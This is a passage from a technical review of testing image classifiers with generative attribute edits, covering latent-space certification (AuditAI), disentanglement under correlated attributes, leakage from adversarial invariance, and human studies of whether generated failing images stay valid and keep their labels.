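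Even a model whose answers always matched people's would leave a problem, because it gives a yes-or-no answer about a gradual change. Suppose an edit makes the frames of a pair of glasses thinner and paler. The glasses are still there, so the correct answer is "no change", but it is reasonable for a classifier's confidence to drop. Some of the "spurious" sensitivity to frame style could be this kind of reasonable drop.

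Channels also change more than one attribute. The team treats a channel as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses, even if it also slightly changes the eyebrows. This rule keeps them from blaming the classifier for responding to the glasses, but they could miss a dependence on the eyebrows.

For subjects that need expert knowledge, such as medical images or dog breeds, the team doesn't trust a general model to judge relevance, so it uses the simplified version. That version can find pictures that change the classifier's output, but it can't determine whether the change is an error.

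DETECT's pictures can also serve as training data. Chen's team retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on 80% CelebA photographs and 20% generated pictures. Accuracy on held-out generated pictures rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on CelebA stayed at 99.7%. The vision-language model labelled the generated pictures in both the training and test sets, so the improvement partly reflects closer agreement with that model.

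### From diagnosis to proof

A search that finds no failing edit doesn't prove that none exists, as Joshi's results with AttGAN showed. Certification aims to establish that every edit within a given range leaves the classifier's output correct.

Researchers had developed such proofs for small pixel disturbances. They aren't practical for attributes, because turning a head by five degrees changes many pixels by large amounts. A range of pixel values wide enough to include the turned head would also include countless meaningless pictures, and hardly any classifier could get all of them right.

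*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) moves the proof that certifies a classifier into latent space. In its system, AuditAI, an encoder $e$ converts a photograph into a latent code $z_0 = e(x)$. A generator can rebuild the picture from that code, and a small classifier outputs the label from the same code. Changing numbers in the code and looking at the generated pictures shows which ones represent pose, for example. The proof uses only the code and the classifier, so it doesn't require generating any images.

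A specification is an interval in latent space together with a requirement on the output. If $z_i$ is the number for pose, the interval is

$$S_i = \{\,z : |z_i - z_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

with the rest of the code fixed, and the requirement is that the correct label keeps the highest score for every $z$ in $S_i$. The verifier computes an upper bound on each wrong label's score and a lower bound on the correct label's score. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, the specification holds.

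### An interval through one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. If the input interval has midpoint $m$ and half-width $r$, the output interval has

$$\text{midpoint} = Wm + b, \qquad \text{half-width} = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose the code has two numbers, $p$ for pose and $g$ for glasses, and the layer computes a score for each label (the numbers are again invented):

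$$s_{\text{glasses}} = 0.4p + g - 0.5, \qquad s_{\text{none}} = 0.6p + 0.2g - 0.2$$

For a face with glasses, $p = 1$ and $g = 2$, so the scores are 1.9 and 0.8. Now let $p$ vary by 0.5 in either direction while $g$ stays fixed. The half-widths are $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so

$$s_{\text{glasses}} \in [1.7,\ 2.1], \qquad s_{\text{none}} \in [0.5,\ 1.1]$$

Even in the worst case, "glasses" scores higher, 1.7 to 1.1. This certifies the classifier's answer for all poses from 0.5 to 1.5, although the verifier has tested none of them individually.

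If $p$ may vary by 1.5, the intervals become $[1.3,\ 2.5]$ and $[-0.1,\ 1.7]$, which overlap, so the proof fails. "Glasses" still wins at every pose in the range, because its score exceeds that of "none" by $1.3 - 0.2p$, which is at least 0.8. The proof fails because it compares the lowest score for "glasses", at one end of the range, with the highest score for "none", at the other. By design, the method may fail to certify a safe classifier, but it can't certify one that fails somewhere in the interval.

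In a deeper network, each layer passes its output interval to the next. Between layers, an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is applied to both ends of the interval. The bounds tend to get looser with each layer, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a refined method that keeps them tighter. They also include the worst-case scores in the classifier's training loss, which makes the trained classifier easier to certify.

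As a result, AuditAI requires the developer to build the classifier on the shared encoder and train it for certification, so it can't certify a classifier that somebody else has already built. The team considers a version for finished classifiers, which would propagate the bounds through the generator and the pixels, but expects its certified ranges to be too narrow for practical use.

### What AuditAI could certify

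The team tested AuditAI on faces, photographs of towers, chest X-rays and ImageNet, and reported the verified error, which is the share of test images for which the method couldn't prove that the output stays correct over the whole interval.

| Task | Attribute varied | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting glasses | Pose | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| Detecting glasses | Expression | 1% | 13% | 29% | 58% |
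| Detecting vegetation on towers | Clouds | 2% | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Detecting vegetation on towers | Brightness | 1% | 18% | 35% | 49% |

Each column comes from a classifier trained for that value of $\varepsilon$. A single classifier trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ gave similar results when tested for certification over all the ranges. For pneumonia in X-rays, the verified error rose from 2% to 43% over the same values of $\varepsilon$. Certification was harder on 100 ImageNet classes, where the verified error was 20% at the smallest interval and 89% at one four times as wide.

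AuditAI covered wider ranges than certification at the pixel level. When both methods had a verified error of 88% on ImageNet, meaning they could certify only about one image in eight, AuditAI's intervals were 20% of the typical size of the latent numbers, against 0.21% for the pixel method. When the intervals were translated back into pixels, AuditAI's variations were only about 20% larger. (The paper's introduction gives 25% and describes the 88% as accuracy, but the detailed results list it as error.)

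The team also trained classifiers on one collection of X-rays and tested them on 5,000 images from another. AuditAI's classifier identified pneumonia with 84% accuracy, compared with 80% for the one trained with pixel-level certification. This is a useful result on real images, but it measures ordinary accuracy, and the team doesn't report whether the classifier made fewer errors inside the certified range than outside it.

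### What the guarantee covers

The proof applies to the part of the classifier after the encoder, and covers every latent code in the interval around one encoded image. It doesn't show that the interval matches the range of the attribute in the world. The paper introduces the idea with a face turned by up to 30 degrees, but its results are in units of $\varepsilon$, and it doesn't measure how many degrees of rotation an $\varepsilon$ of 1 corresponds to. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention methods that certify rotations or brightness changes directly in the pixels. Those methods have a definite scale, but they only work for changes that a formula can describe, which excludes changes like adding a smile.

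A real change in an attribute may also move the code in ways that the interval doesn't include. When a person turns their head, the shadows on the face change too, and the encoder may register this in numbers that the specification holds fixed. One of the team's own experiments bears on this. They took 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified for brightness and changed the brightness directly in the pixels. By their test, 96 of the images were open to attack in the case of the narrowest interval, and 85 with a wider one. The team sees this as confirmation that the certificates are robust. But a proof should have no exceptions within its range, so these failures suggest that the range in latent space isn't the same as a range of real brightness. (The test itself relied on cautious bounds, so some of the images may have been safe.)

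The label could also change within the interval. To check this for X-rays, the team generated images from codes in intervals of different widths and gave them to an independent pneumonia classifier. Its predictions matched the intended label for 85% of the images at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 75% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Some of the mismatches are probably the independent classifier's errors, but the decline suggests that wider intervals contain more images with doubtful labels. In a separate study, people who chose between real and generated X-rays did no better than guessing up to $\varepsilon = 1$, but were right more than 70% of the time from $\varepsilon = 4$. The team recommends leaving such wide intervals out of a classifier's specification sheet. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who can't be expected to notice medically impossible images.

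The last difficulty is that the proofs do not cover new photographs. Each proof applies to one image, with the rest of its code fixed. The team proposes to combine the intervals of all the training images into one overall range for each attribute. A user would encode a new photograph, check whether its number for pose lies in that range, and rely on the classifier if it does. But a new face can have an ordinary pose and still differ from every certified image in its lighting or background, and no one has computed a bound for such a face.

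## Does the edit change only the chosen attribute?

Lample and colleagues define a code as attribute-invariant if two pictures that differ only in the attribute, such as the same person with and without glasses, get the same code. They had no such pairs to train on, so their loss instead requires that a discriminator can't predict the attribute from the code. The two conditions are compatible only when attributes occur independently of one another. When attributes are correlated, a model that fully meets the second condition can't change only the chosen attribute.

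### How removing one attribute removes another

Heavy makeup and long hair often occur together in CelebA. Suppose a training set of 2,000 faces has these (invented) counts:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 900 | 100 |
| No makeup | 100 | 900 |

Let $a$ be makeup, the attribute to edit, and $b$ long hair. Someone who knows only the hair length can guess the makeup correctly for 90% of the faces. In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, hair length reveals

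$$I(a;b) = H(a) - H(a \mid b) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53$$

where $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about makeup and $H(a \mid b)$ is what remains of it once the hair length is known. (If only 5% of faces had makeup, with the same 90% and 10%, the figure would be about 0.12 bits.) A code that recorded hair length exactly would reveal at least 0.53 bits about makeup. A fully invariant code must reveal none, so it can't record hair length.

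The decoder still has to generate some hair, and its only input besides the code is the makeup value. The codes of faces with and without makeup have the same distribution, so if the decoder reproduces the faces with makeup faithfully, 90% of the pictures it generates with $a = 1$ have long hair, whichever group the codes came from. So when a tester adds makeup to the faces without it, the share with long hair rises from 10% to 90%, which means that hair length changes in at least 80% of these faces.

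This result assumes that the code is exactly invariant, that reconstructions show long hair as often as the originals do, and that the decoder receives no other information about hair. A less faithful decoder might draw blurred, medium-length hair, but the hair's length would still depend on the makeup value.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only the chosen attribute. The code could contain a yes/no entry for whether the hair has the usual length for that makeup value. This entry is "yes" for 90% of faces in both groups, so it gives no information about makeup on its own. The decoder can combine it with the makeup value to reconstruct the hair correctly for all 2,000 faces. But switching the makeup value then changes the hair every time. Switching it back restores the original, so reversibility doesn't show that an edit is selective either.

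Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of the argument in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*. They divide a code into one part per attribute and show that if two attributes are correlated, forcing their parts to be independent makes at least one part lose information about its attribute. In an attribute editor, the decoder receives the exact value of $a$, so the lost information must be about $b$.

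They propose a weaker condition, conditional independence. For the makeup editor, it would require that among faces with the same hair length, the code $z$ reveals nothing about makeup:

$$I(a; z \mid b) = 0$$

The code may then keep the hair length, as a selective edit requires. Funke's team compared the conditions on a small problem with an exact solution. A linear model estimated two numbers, which had a correlation of 0.8, from noisy measurements. With no independence condition, the model explained 91.9% of the variance in data like its training data and 87.6% in data without the correlation. Full independence reduced these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%, while conditional independence gave 90.9% in both cases.

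To train a network this way, the team swaps parts of the codes between images that share an attribute value, and a discriminator tries to distinguish the swapped codes from real ones. On a selection of CelebA faces in which most men smiled and most women didn't, a network trained without the condition misjudged 49% of the unsmiling men, compared with 25% for one trained with it. These networks had no decoder, so the experiment tested only the codes, not edited pictures. The method also needs labels for $b$, works only for attributes with separate values such as yes and no, and needs more computation for each added attribute.

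### When the code keeps a trace

In practice, the removal is often incomplete. A discriminator that does no better than guessing seems to show that the attribute has gone from the code, but Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, explain why it doesn't. The information in the code depends on the best possible predictor $r$:

$$I(z;a) = H(a) - \min_r \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log r(a \mid z)\big]$$

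Any actual discriminator has a loss at least as large as this minimum, so its performance gives only a lower bound on the information left in the code. Guaranteeing invariance would require an upper bound.

A fresh classifier can detect an attribute in the codes even when the adversary trained to remove it does no better than guessing. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets and used an adversary, which works like Lample's discriminator, to remove the writer's race, gender or age from the codes. In one test the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. In the other tests, new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% on codes from networks trained without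 an adversary, so the adversary had removed some of the information. Using a larger adversary, giving the adversary more weight and using several adversaries at once all helped, but none of these removed everything.

Moyer's team found a larger gap on census records. A classifier predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy from codes trained against an adversary, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The team's own method, which limits the information in the code without an adversary, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 77.6%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also describes a classifier recovering attributes after adversarial training. It explains this partly by the adversaries' limited capacity and partly by correlations between the attributes and what the network has to predict.

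A higher adversarial weight can reduce the leak. *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (2022), working with recordings of brain activity, fitted a separate classifier after every round of training and found less leakage at higher weights. In an image editor, however, a higher weight also pushes the code towards full invariance, which makes the hair problem more likely, while a low weight gives weak control over the attribute.

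None of these recovery results comes from an image editor, and similar results for an editor would need careful interpretation. A newly trained classifier that recovers makeup from the code may be using hair length, which the code should keep, or a trace of the makeup itself. Even a trace does no harm if the decoder ignores it, a possibility that *A Cyclically-Trained Adversarial Network for Invariant Representation Learning* (Chen, Konrad and Ishwar, 2019) describes for its own image model. To discourage traces, its training method encodes each edited picture again and penalises any difference between the new code and the original picture's code. A tester has to look at the edited pictures to find out whether the control works.

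### Why more photographs don't help

The 0.53 bits depend on the proportions in the table, not on the number of faces. With two million photographs in the same proportions, the discriminator would create the same pressure to remove hair length, and it would have more examples from which to learn the connection.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, found a related problem in variational autoencoders trained without attribute labels. These models assume that the numbers in the code are independent. If each number controlled one attribute, the attributes in images generated from random codes would also be independent, and combinations that are rare because of correlations in the data would appear too often. They prove that such a model can match correlated data perfectly only if its code mixes the attributes. Even unlimited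 data wouldn't solve this problem, because the proof concerns the true distribution.

Researchers trained 4,260 models on simple artificial images in which they could set the correlations between attributes. When an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle, the score for how much the models mixed the two was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. Labelling both attributes in 100 images and using the labels to correct the trained code reduced the score to 0.17. Using 10,000 labelled images reduced it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one attribute worked better and often separated the attributes completely. Such pairs are hard to get for faces, though neighbouring video frames might sometimes work.

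For the makeup editor, a tester has several options:

- **Balance the data.** Keeping 100 faces from each cell of the table makes hair length useless for predicting makeup, but leaves only 400 of the 2,000 faces. Balancing ten more yes/no attributes as well would require faces in 4,096 different combinations.
- **Label hair length and give it to the decoder.** The tester can then change makeup while holding hair length fixed. This depends on the 200 faces with unusual combinations. With none, the decoder would have to extrapolate. One of Träuble's models did reconstruct combinations it had never seen, but its images were far simpler than faces.
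- **Confine the edit with a mask.** If $m$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, the final picture is $m \odot x' + (1-m) \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $x'$ is the edited picture and $x$ is the original. The hair outside the mask can't change. But a mask around the eyes also lets the eyebrows change, and no small mask suits an attribute such as age.

Luo and colleagues apply a similar restriction to StyleGAN2's style channels. Their text-guided editor ignores every channel whose intended change is below a threshold. This should remove many small side effects, but a channel that changes both makeup and hair would remain.

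The remaining option is to accept the side effects and measure them.

### What attribute labels settle

Even without correlations, photographs alone don't determine which controls a model learns. Suppose a model draws faces from two independent numbers, $u$ for hair length and $v$ for lighting, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$u' = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v' = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

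The variables $u'$ and $v'$ are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder that converts them back to $u$ and $v$ before generating an image produces the same distribution of faces, but changing $u'$ alone alters both hair and lighting. Someone who has only the photographs can't tell which of the two models is right.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that infinitely many such rearrangements exist for any code with two or more independent numbers. Learning separate controls without labels is therefore impossible unless researchers make assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they couldn't identify the good models without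 labels.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that build in suitable assumptions. For instance, the label-free autoencoder by Hu and colleagues relies on the assumption that an image consists of attributes that can be stored in separate parts of the code and exchanged between images. The theorem also doesn't cover labeled attributes. If the decoder receives the true makeup value for every training face, the mixture of hair and lighting above can't replace the makeup control.

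Labels for makeup still don't force the rest of the face to stay the same. An encoder could store the lighting value $v$ for faces without makeup and $-v$ for faces with it, and the decoder could reverse the sign for faces with makeup. Every reconstruction would be perfect and makeup couldn't be predicted from the code, so both terms of the Fader loss would be satisfied. But adding makeup to a brightly lit face would also make it dark. Neural networks probably avoid such solutions because a single rule for all faces is easier to learn, but this is an assumption about the model, and the labels don't guarantee it. Labelling the lighting too, and giving that label to the decoder, would remove this ambiguity.

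### Measuring selectivity

Testers have no correct edited image to compare the result with. Hadjeres and Nielsen (2019) point out in *Variation Network* that no training example exists in two versions with different attributes. Testers therefore have to estimate indirectly whether an edit changed only the chosen attribute.

A common method is to score the pictures with classifiers for many attributes and tabulate the average change after each edit. The numbers in this example are invented:

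| Edit | Makeup score | Long-hair score | Glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add makeup | +0.74 | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| Lengthen hair | +0.12 | +0.80 | −0.01 |
| Add glasses | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.82 |

The diagonal cells show the intended changes, and the other cells show the side effects. The tester should measure changes from the reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors don't count as side effects. Chen, Konrad and Ishwar similarly use pretrained networks to check whether edited pictures show the requested value and keep their other properties.

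The weakness of this method is that the scoring classifiers may have learned the same correlations as the editor. A hair classifier trained on CelebA might respond to makeup, so some of the +0.31 could be the classifier's error. It could also miss a real change in hair because the rest of the face looks as expected. Averages can hide side effects if hair gets longer on some faces and shorter on others. The table also can't include attributes that have no classifier.

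Disentanglement scores rate the latent code rather than the images. One widely used score is based on how important each number in the code is for predicting each attribute. With two attributes, a number scores 0.53 if its importance is split 90% to 10% between them, and 0 if it is split evenly. StyleGAN2's style channels have a disentanglement score of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for its intermediate code (the W space). The higher score is a good reason to prefer style channels, but it describes the code as a whole, so a tester can't use it to determine how selective a particular makeup edit will be. Chen and colleagues, who built DETECT on these channels, acknowledge that the separation is imperfect.

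Correlated attributes make these scores less reliable. Träuble's team found that overall scores could miss when a single correlated pair was mixed, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that different scores don't always agree on which codes are disentangled. Funke and colleagues suggest testing instead whether a network still predicts each attribute well when the correlations change. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) still uses the older scores, and reports that one falls only from 0.837 to about 0.80 when correlations are introduced into artificial images. This is encouraging, but an overall score could hide one badly mixed pair.

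Human ratings at least partly avoid the associations that the scoring classifiers have learned, and they match what a tester usually means by "only the makeup changed". But they are expensive, and people report only on the attributes in the questionnaire. Balakrishnan's team discovered the added earrings after the rating was finished. People can also overlook faint changes in texture or brightness that affect a classifier.

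### Side effects of current editors

Diffusion and text-guided editors usually don't require a code that is invariant to the edited attribute, so the argument from correlated attributes doesn't show that they must change the hair. Inversion can preserve the hair in the noise it recovers from the original image. But these models also learn which attributes occur together, and stronger guidance can strengthen those associations as it makes the edit more visible.

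Side effects were still common in 2026. The editors in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* often lightened skin, and some in *AttDiff-GAN* added glasses when making a face older. Correlation plausibly explains the glasses, since older people wear them more often. It explains the lighter skin less easily, and that change may instead reflect the faces most common in the editors' training data. These findings come from different editors, requests and scoring methods, so they don't show whether diffusion models are more selective than the older autoencoders.

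### When measuring side effects is enough

If the tester measures an edit's side effects and only wants to find mistakes, those side effects are largely unimportant. When the edited face is valid and still smiling, "not smiling" is the wrong output whether the change in makeup or the change in hair caused the error.

Measurement can also be enough for finding the cause. Suppose adding makeup changes the makeup rating by 1 and the hair rating by 0.5, and lowers the classifier's smile score by 0.20. A hair edit changes the makeup rating by 0.2 and the hair rating by 1, and lowers the score by 0.31. If $m$ and $h$ are the effects of one unit of makeup and hair, then

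$$m + 0.5h = -0.20, \qquad 0.2m + h = -0.31$$

The solution is $m = -0.05$ and $h = -0.30$. Three quarters of the drop after the makeup edit came from the change in hair, and a tester who hadn't measured that change would have attributed the whole drop to makeup.

The calculation assumes that the ratings are accurate, that the two effects add up, and that nothing else changed. It also needs edits that change makeup and hair in different proportions. If both edits changed the two attributes equally, the equations would have the same left-hand side and could not separate $m$ from $h$. If the proportions were nearly equal, small rating errors would produce large errors in $m$ and $h$.

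The tester could instead keep only the image pairs in which the hair stayed the same. In the example with 2,000 faces and a fully invariant code, at most 20% of the faces without makeup would pass this check, and those might not be typical of faces without makeup.

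## Is the edited image still valid, and is its label still right?

A tester who only wants to find a smile classifier's mistakes can tolerate an edit that adds an earring, but not one that removes the smile. Even a few label-changing edits can spoil the results, because an accurate classifier seldom fails on a good test image but changes its output nearly every time the correct label changes.

Suppose a tester edits 1,000 smiling faces (the numbers are invented). The edit removes the smile from 20 of them, and the classifier correctly outputs "not smiling" for 18 of those. It errs on 1% of the other 980 faces, or about 10. The tester assumes that everyone is still smiling and counts about 28 failures, but 18 of them, or about 65%, are correct answers. The tester also misses two real mistakes, where the smile is gone but the classifier still outputs "smiling".

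If $q$ is the share of edits that change the label, $r$ the share of those on which the classifier gives the new label, and $e$ its error rate on the remaining edits, then

$$\text{share of false failures} = \frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,e}$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $r = 0.9$, the result depends heavily on the quality of the classifier:

| Error rate $e$ | True failures per 1,000 edits | False failures | Share false |
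|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 18 | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 18 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18 | 95% |

Riccio and Tonella mention their earlier study, which fits this pattern. In that study, images that made a classifier fail were more often invalid when the classifier was good.

Searching for failures finds more of them but doesn't lower the share that are false. If a program tries up to 100 independent edits on each face and stops when the classifier's output changes, it finds a "failure" for 94% of the faces, but 65% of those failures are still false. Joshi's team reported high success rates without checking perceived gender, so those rates could also include false failures.

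### What people saw in the failing images

Riccio and Tonella measured the mixture for five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. DeepJanus redraws digits as vector graphics and bends their outlines. Feature Perturbations changes the values inside the first layers of a GAN. The fifth, *SINVAD* (2020), searches a VAE's latent space instead of the pixels to find more plausible images. It adds a random amount to one number of the latent code at a time and uses the classifier's output to guide the search towards an error.

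Each tool produced 100 failing images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. Two people judged each image, and 220 people took part in total. For MNIST they chose a digit or "not a handwritten digit", and for SVHN they chose a digit or "not a house number". For ImageNet they chose the expected class, the class the classifier had output, another object, or no real object. The table gives the share of images they found valid, followed by the share of valid images that kept the original label.

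| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

SINVAD produces images that people recognise, as intended. Two judges agreed about the validity of 74 of its 100 house-number images and accepted 67 of those as valid. But they read the original digit in only about six of the 67. Most of the other accepted images were good pictures of a different digit, which the classifier may have read correctly.

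Every image in the study had changed the classifier's output, so the second percentage is the share of valid images that are true failures. It doesn't show how often a random move in latent space changes a digit. The judges may also have misread some images that kept their original label. DLFuzz changes the pixels only slightly, yet people read the original digit in just half of its house-number images, probably because the pictures are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits. SINVAD's 9% is still far lower.

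The ImageNet figures are the least certain. The two judges agreed on the validity of only 10 of SINVAD's 20 images, and Riccio and Tonella left out the rest, so 60% means six images and 83% means five of those six. If the disputed images count as invalid, which is a reasonable reading of "confidently", SINVAD's validity on ImageNet drops to 30%. The study also used only one starting class per dataset, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet.

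### Why automatic checks pass bad images

Paying people to look at every image is slow, so engineers have built automatic validity checks. The two in this study, DAIV and SelfOracle, both train a VAE on the classifier's training images and measure how well it rebuilds a new image. In simplified form, they accept an image $x$ if

$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2 < t$$

The idea is that a VAE rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. To set the threshold $t$, SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on training images and picks the point that only 0.01% of them should exceed. DAIV picks the threshold that best separates the training images from a collection of unrelated ones, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. (It also takes into account how uncertain the VAE is about each pixel.)

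On ImageNet, both checks accepted all 80 generated images, including six that both judges had rejected. Some of these looked like patches of unrelated things. The VAE had learned edges, textures and colours from a very varied collection, and it could use them to rebuild almost any image, whether or not the parts formed an object.

The checks also rejected valid images. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, and DLFuzz adds faint noise to it. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted. SelfOracle rejected all 46 valid black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, because the training photographs are in colour.

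Overall, the checks matched human judgments on 78% of images. On ImageNet, however, DAIV and SelfOracle scored exactly the same as a check that accepted every image would have. Neither tests whether the label is still right. DAIV accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house-number images, but people confirmed about six of them as true failures.

An attribute editor has the same weakness if the tester checks edited images using the autoencoder's own reconstruction error. The decoder made the image, so the autoencoder can probably reconstruct it well even if the smile is gone.

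### From unnamed numbers to named attributes

SINVAD can change any number in the latent code, including one that may control the digit's shape. An edit to a named attribute is more restricted. For example, adding glasses can change the label "smiling" only through a side effect, such as a flattened mouth. The 9% for house numbers is therefore a poor estimate for attribute edits.

Other attributes are evidence for the label. Ageing a man's face may give him a receding hairline, which makes a face look both older and more masculine, so the same edit to a woman's face may change the gender people perceive. Better selectivity wouldn't prevent this, because the hairline is part of looking older. The tester has to decide whether the edit is safe for each pair of attribute and label. For example, a glasses edit that is safe for a smile classifier may be unsafe for a classifier of perceived age.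 The closest human data on named attributes comes from Luo's study, where 88% to 94% of answers confirmed the label after an edit.

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose edits that should preserve the label. Another model first describes the photograph in words. The language model then lists the words that could change without changing the correct label, proposes alternatives ("snowy" for "foggy"), and writes a new description. A diffusion model draws the new picture from this description, following the edges of the original to keep objects in place. Human evaluators judged that more than 99.7% of the edited ImageNet pictures kept their labels.

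Whether 99.7% is enough depends on the classifier's error rate. If 0.3% of edits change the label and $r$ is again 0.9, about 1% of the reported failures are false for a classifier that misclassifies a quarter of the pictures, compared with 21% for one that misclassifies 1%. The language model's choice can also be wrong. In one of the team's examples, a yellow bird becomes blue and keeps the label "bird". But ImageNet has separate classes for goldfinches and indigo buntings, so recolouring a goldfinch blue could change its correct class.

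*RBT4DNN* (2025) generates test images from written requirements about named features, for example that a face with glasses and a broad smile must be labelled "smiling". The requirement specifies the expected label, so there is no need to assume that an old label still holds. However, the generated image may not show the required features, and the paper lists reducing false positives among its aims for future work.

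### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

Riccio and Tonella's tools differed in their search methods and their generators, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Maryam and colleagues (2024) used one search method with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. Their search starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and makes 25 random variations of its code. It keeps the 10 that bring the classifier closest to an error, combines and varies them to refill the group, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds. It also clamps each number in the code to the range that occurred during the generator's training. Their preliminary experiments indicated that clamping was essential for validity.

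The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes), and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". Each generator started from 100 images per task. Two people again judged each failing image, with 364 judges in total. The table covers the larger of two step sizes and shows how many of the reported failures the judges confirmed as valid and correctly labelled.

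| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 reported failures (33%). With the smaller step size, they confirmed 271 of 715 (38%). The team found failures faster with larger steps and saw no clear evidence that these steps made validity or label preservation worse.

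The diffusion model was the best generator for photographs and the worst for digits. It had learned from colour pictures, and the team suggests that small grey digits offer too little detail for the diffusion process. Its confirmed share was 86% on pizza, where the classifier was 75% accurate, but only 14% on MNIST and 4% on SVHN, where the classifiers were 99.5% and 95.2% accurate. The formula predicts a higher share of true failures for worse classifiers, but the share was lower on SVHN than on MNIST even though the SVHN classifier was worse. The GAN's results don't follow the formula either. How well the generator suits the task probably also matters.

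The GAN received the intended class as an input and the diffusion model received it in a text prompt, but many images from both models still stopped matching their labels. The judges found that 44% of the diffusion model's valid teddy bear pictures no longer showed a teddy bear. The team used a guidance weight of 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search, which was meant to help the pictures keep their labels as the search changed them. However, a lower weight generally makes pictures follow the prompt less closely, so it may have contributed to the lost labels.

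Better pictures also take longer to make. Based on the study's average times, and assuming the program draws one picture at a time, the diffusion search took about ten minutes per reported pizza failure, while the VAE took less than a second.

### Keeping codes close to the average

Clamping excludes extreme values, and truncation goes further by pulling the whole code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

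$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

With $\psi = 0.6$, a number that was 2 above the average ends up 1.2 above it. Pictures near the average look cleaner because the generator learned from many similar examples.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested how truncation affects failing images from StyleGAN2. For each setting, the program searched until it had 25 failures that passed an automatic filter. Two people who didn't know the setting then answered "Is this image a valid example of this class?", which covers both validity and label.

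On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at $\psi = 0.6$, which could easily be chance. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, people accepted 23 without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

An adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ for each starting code only as far as necessary, helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it needed 161 starting codes to obtain 15 accepted failures, or about 11 per failure, compared with 23 at a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 and 46 without truncation.

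Truncation reduces variety. At $\psi = 0.6$, the average perceptual difference between accepted MNIST images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The unusual combinations that testers look for tend to lie far from the average code. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues target these rare cases. Their tool divides a VAE's latent space into regions of equal probability and picks tests that cover combinations of regions, with an option to concentrate on rare ones. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that methods of this type often have difficulty keeping the images valid.

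### Searching towards another class

Some generators move an image towards a different class on purpose. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built Mimicry, the tool that DETECT's developers used as a baseline. Mimicry looks up the classifier's second choice for an image, generates examples of that class, and mixes their codes with the original code:

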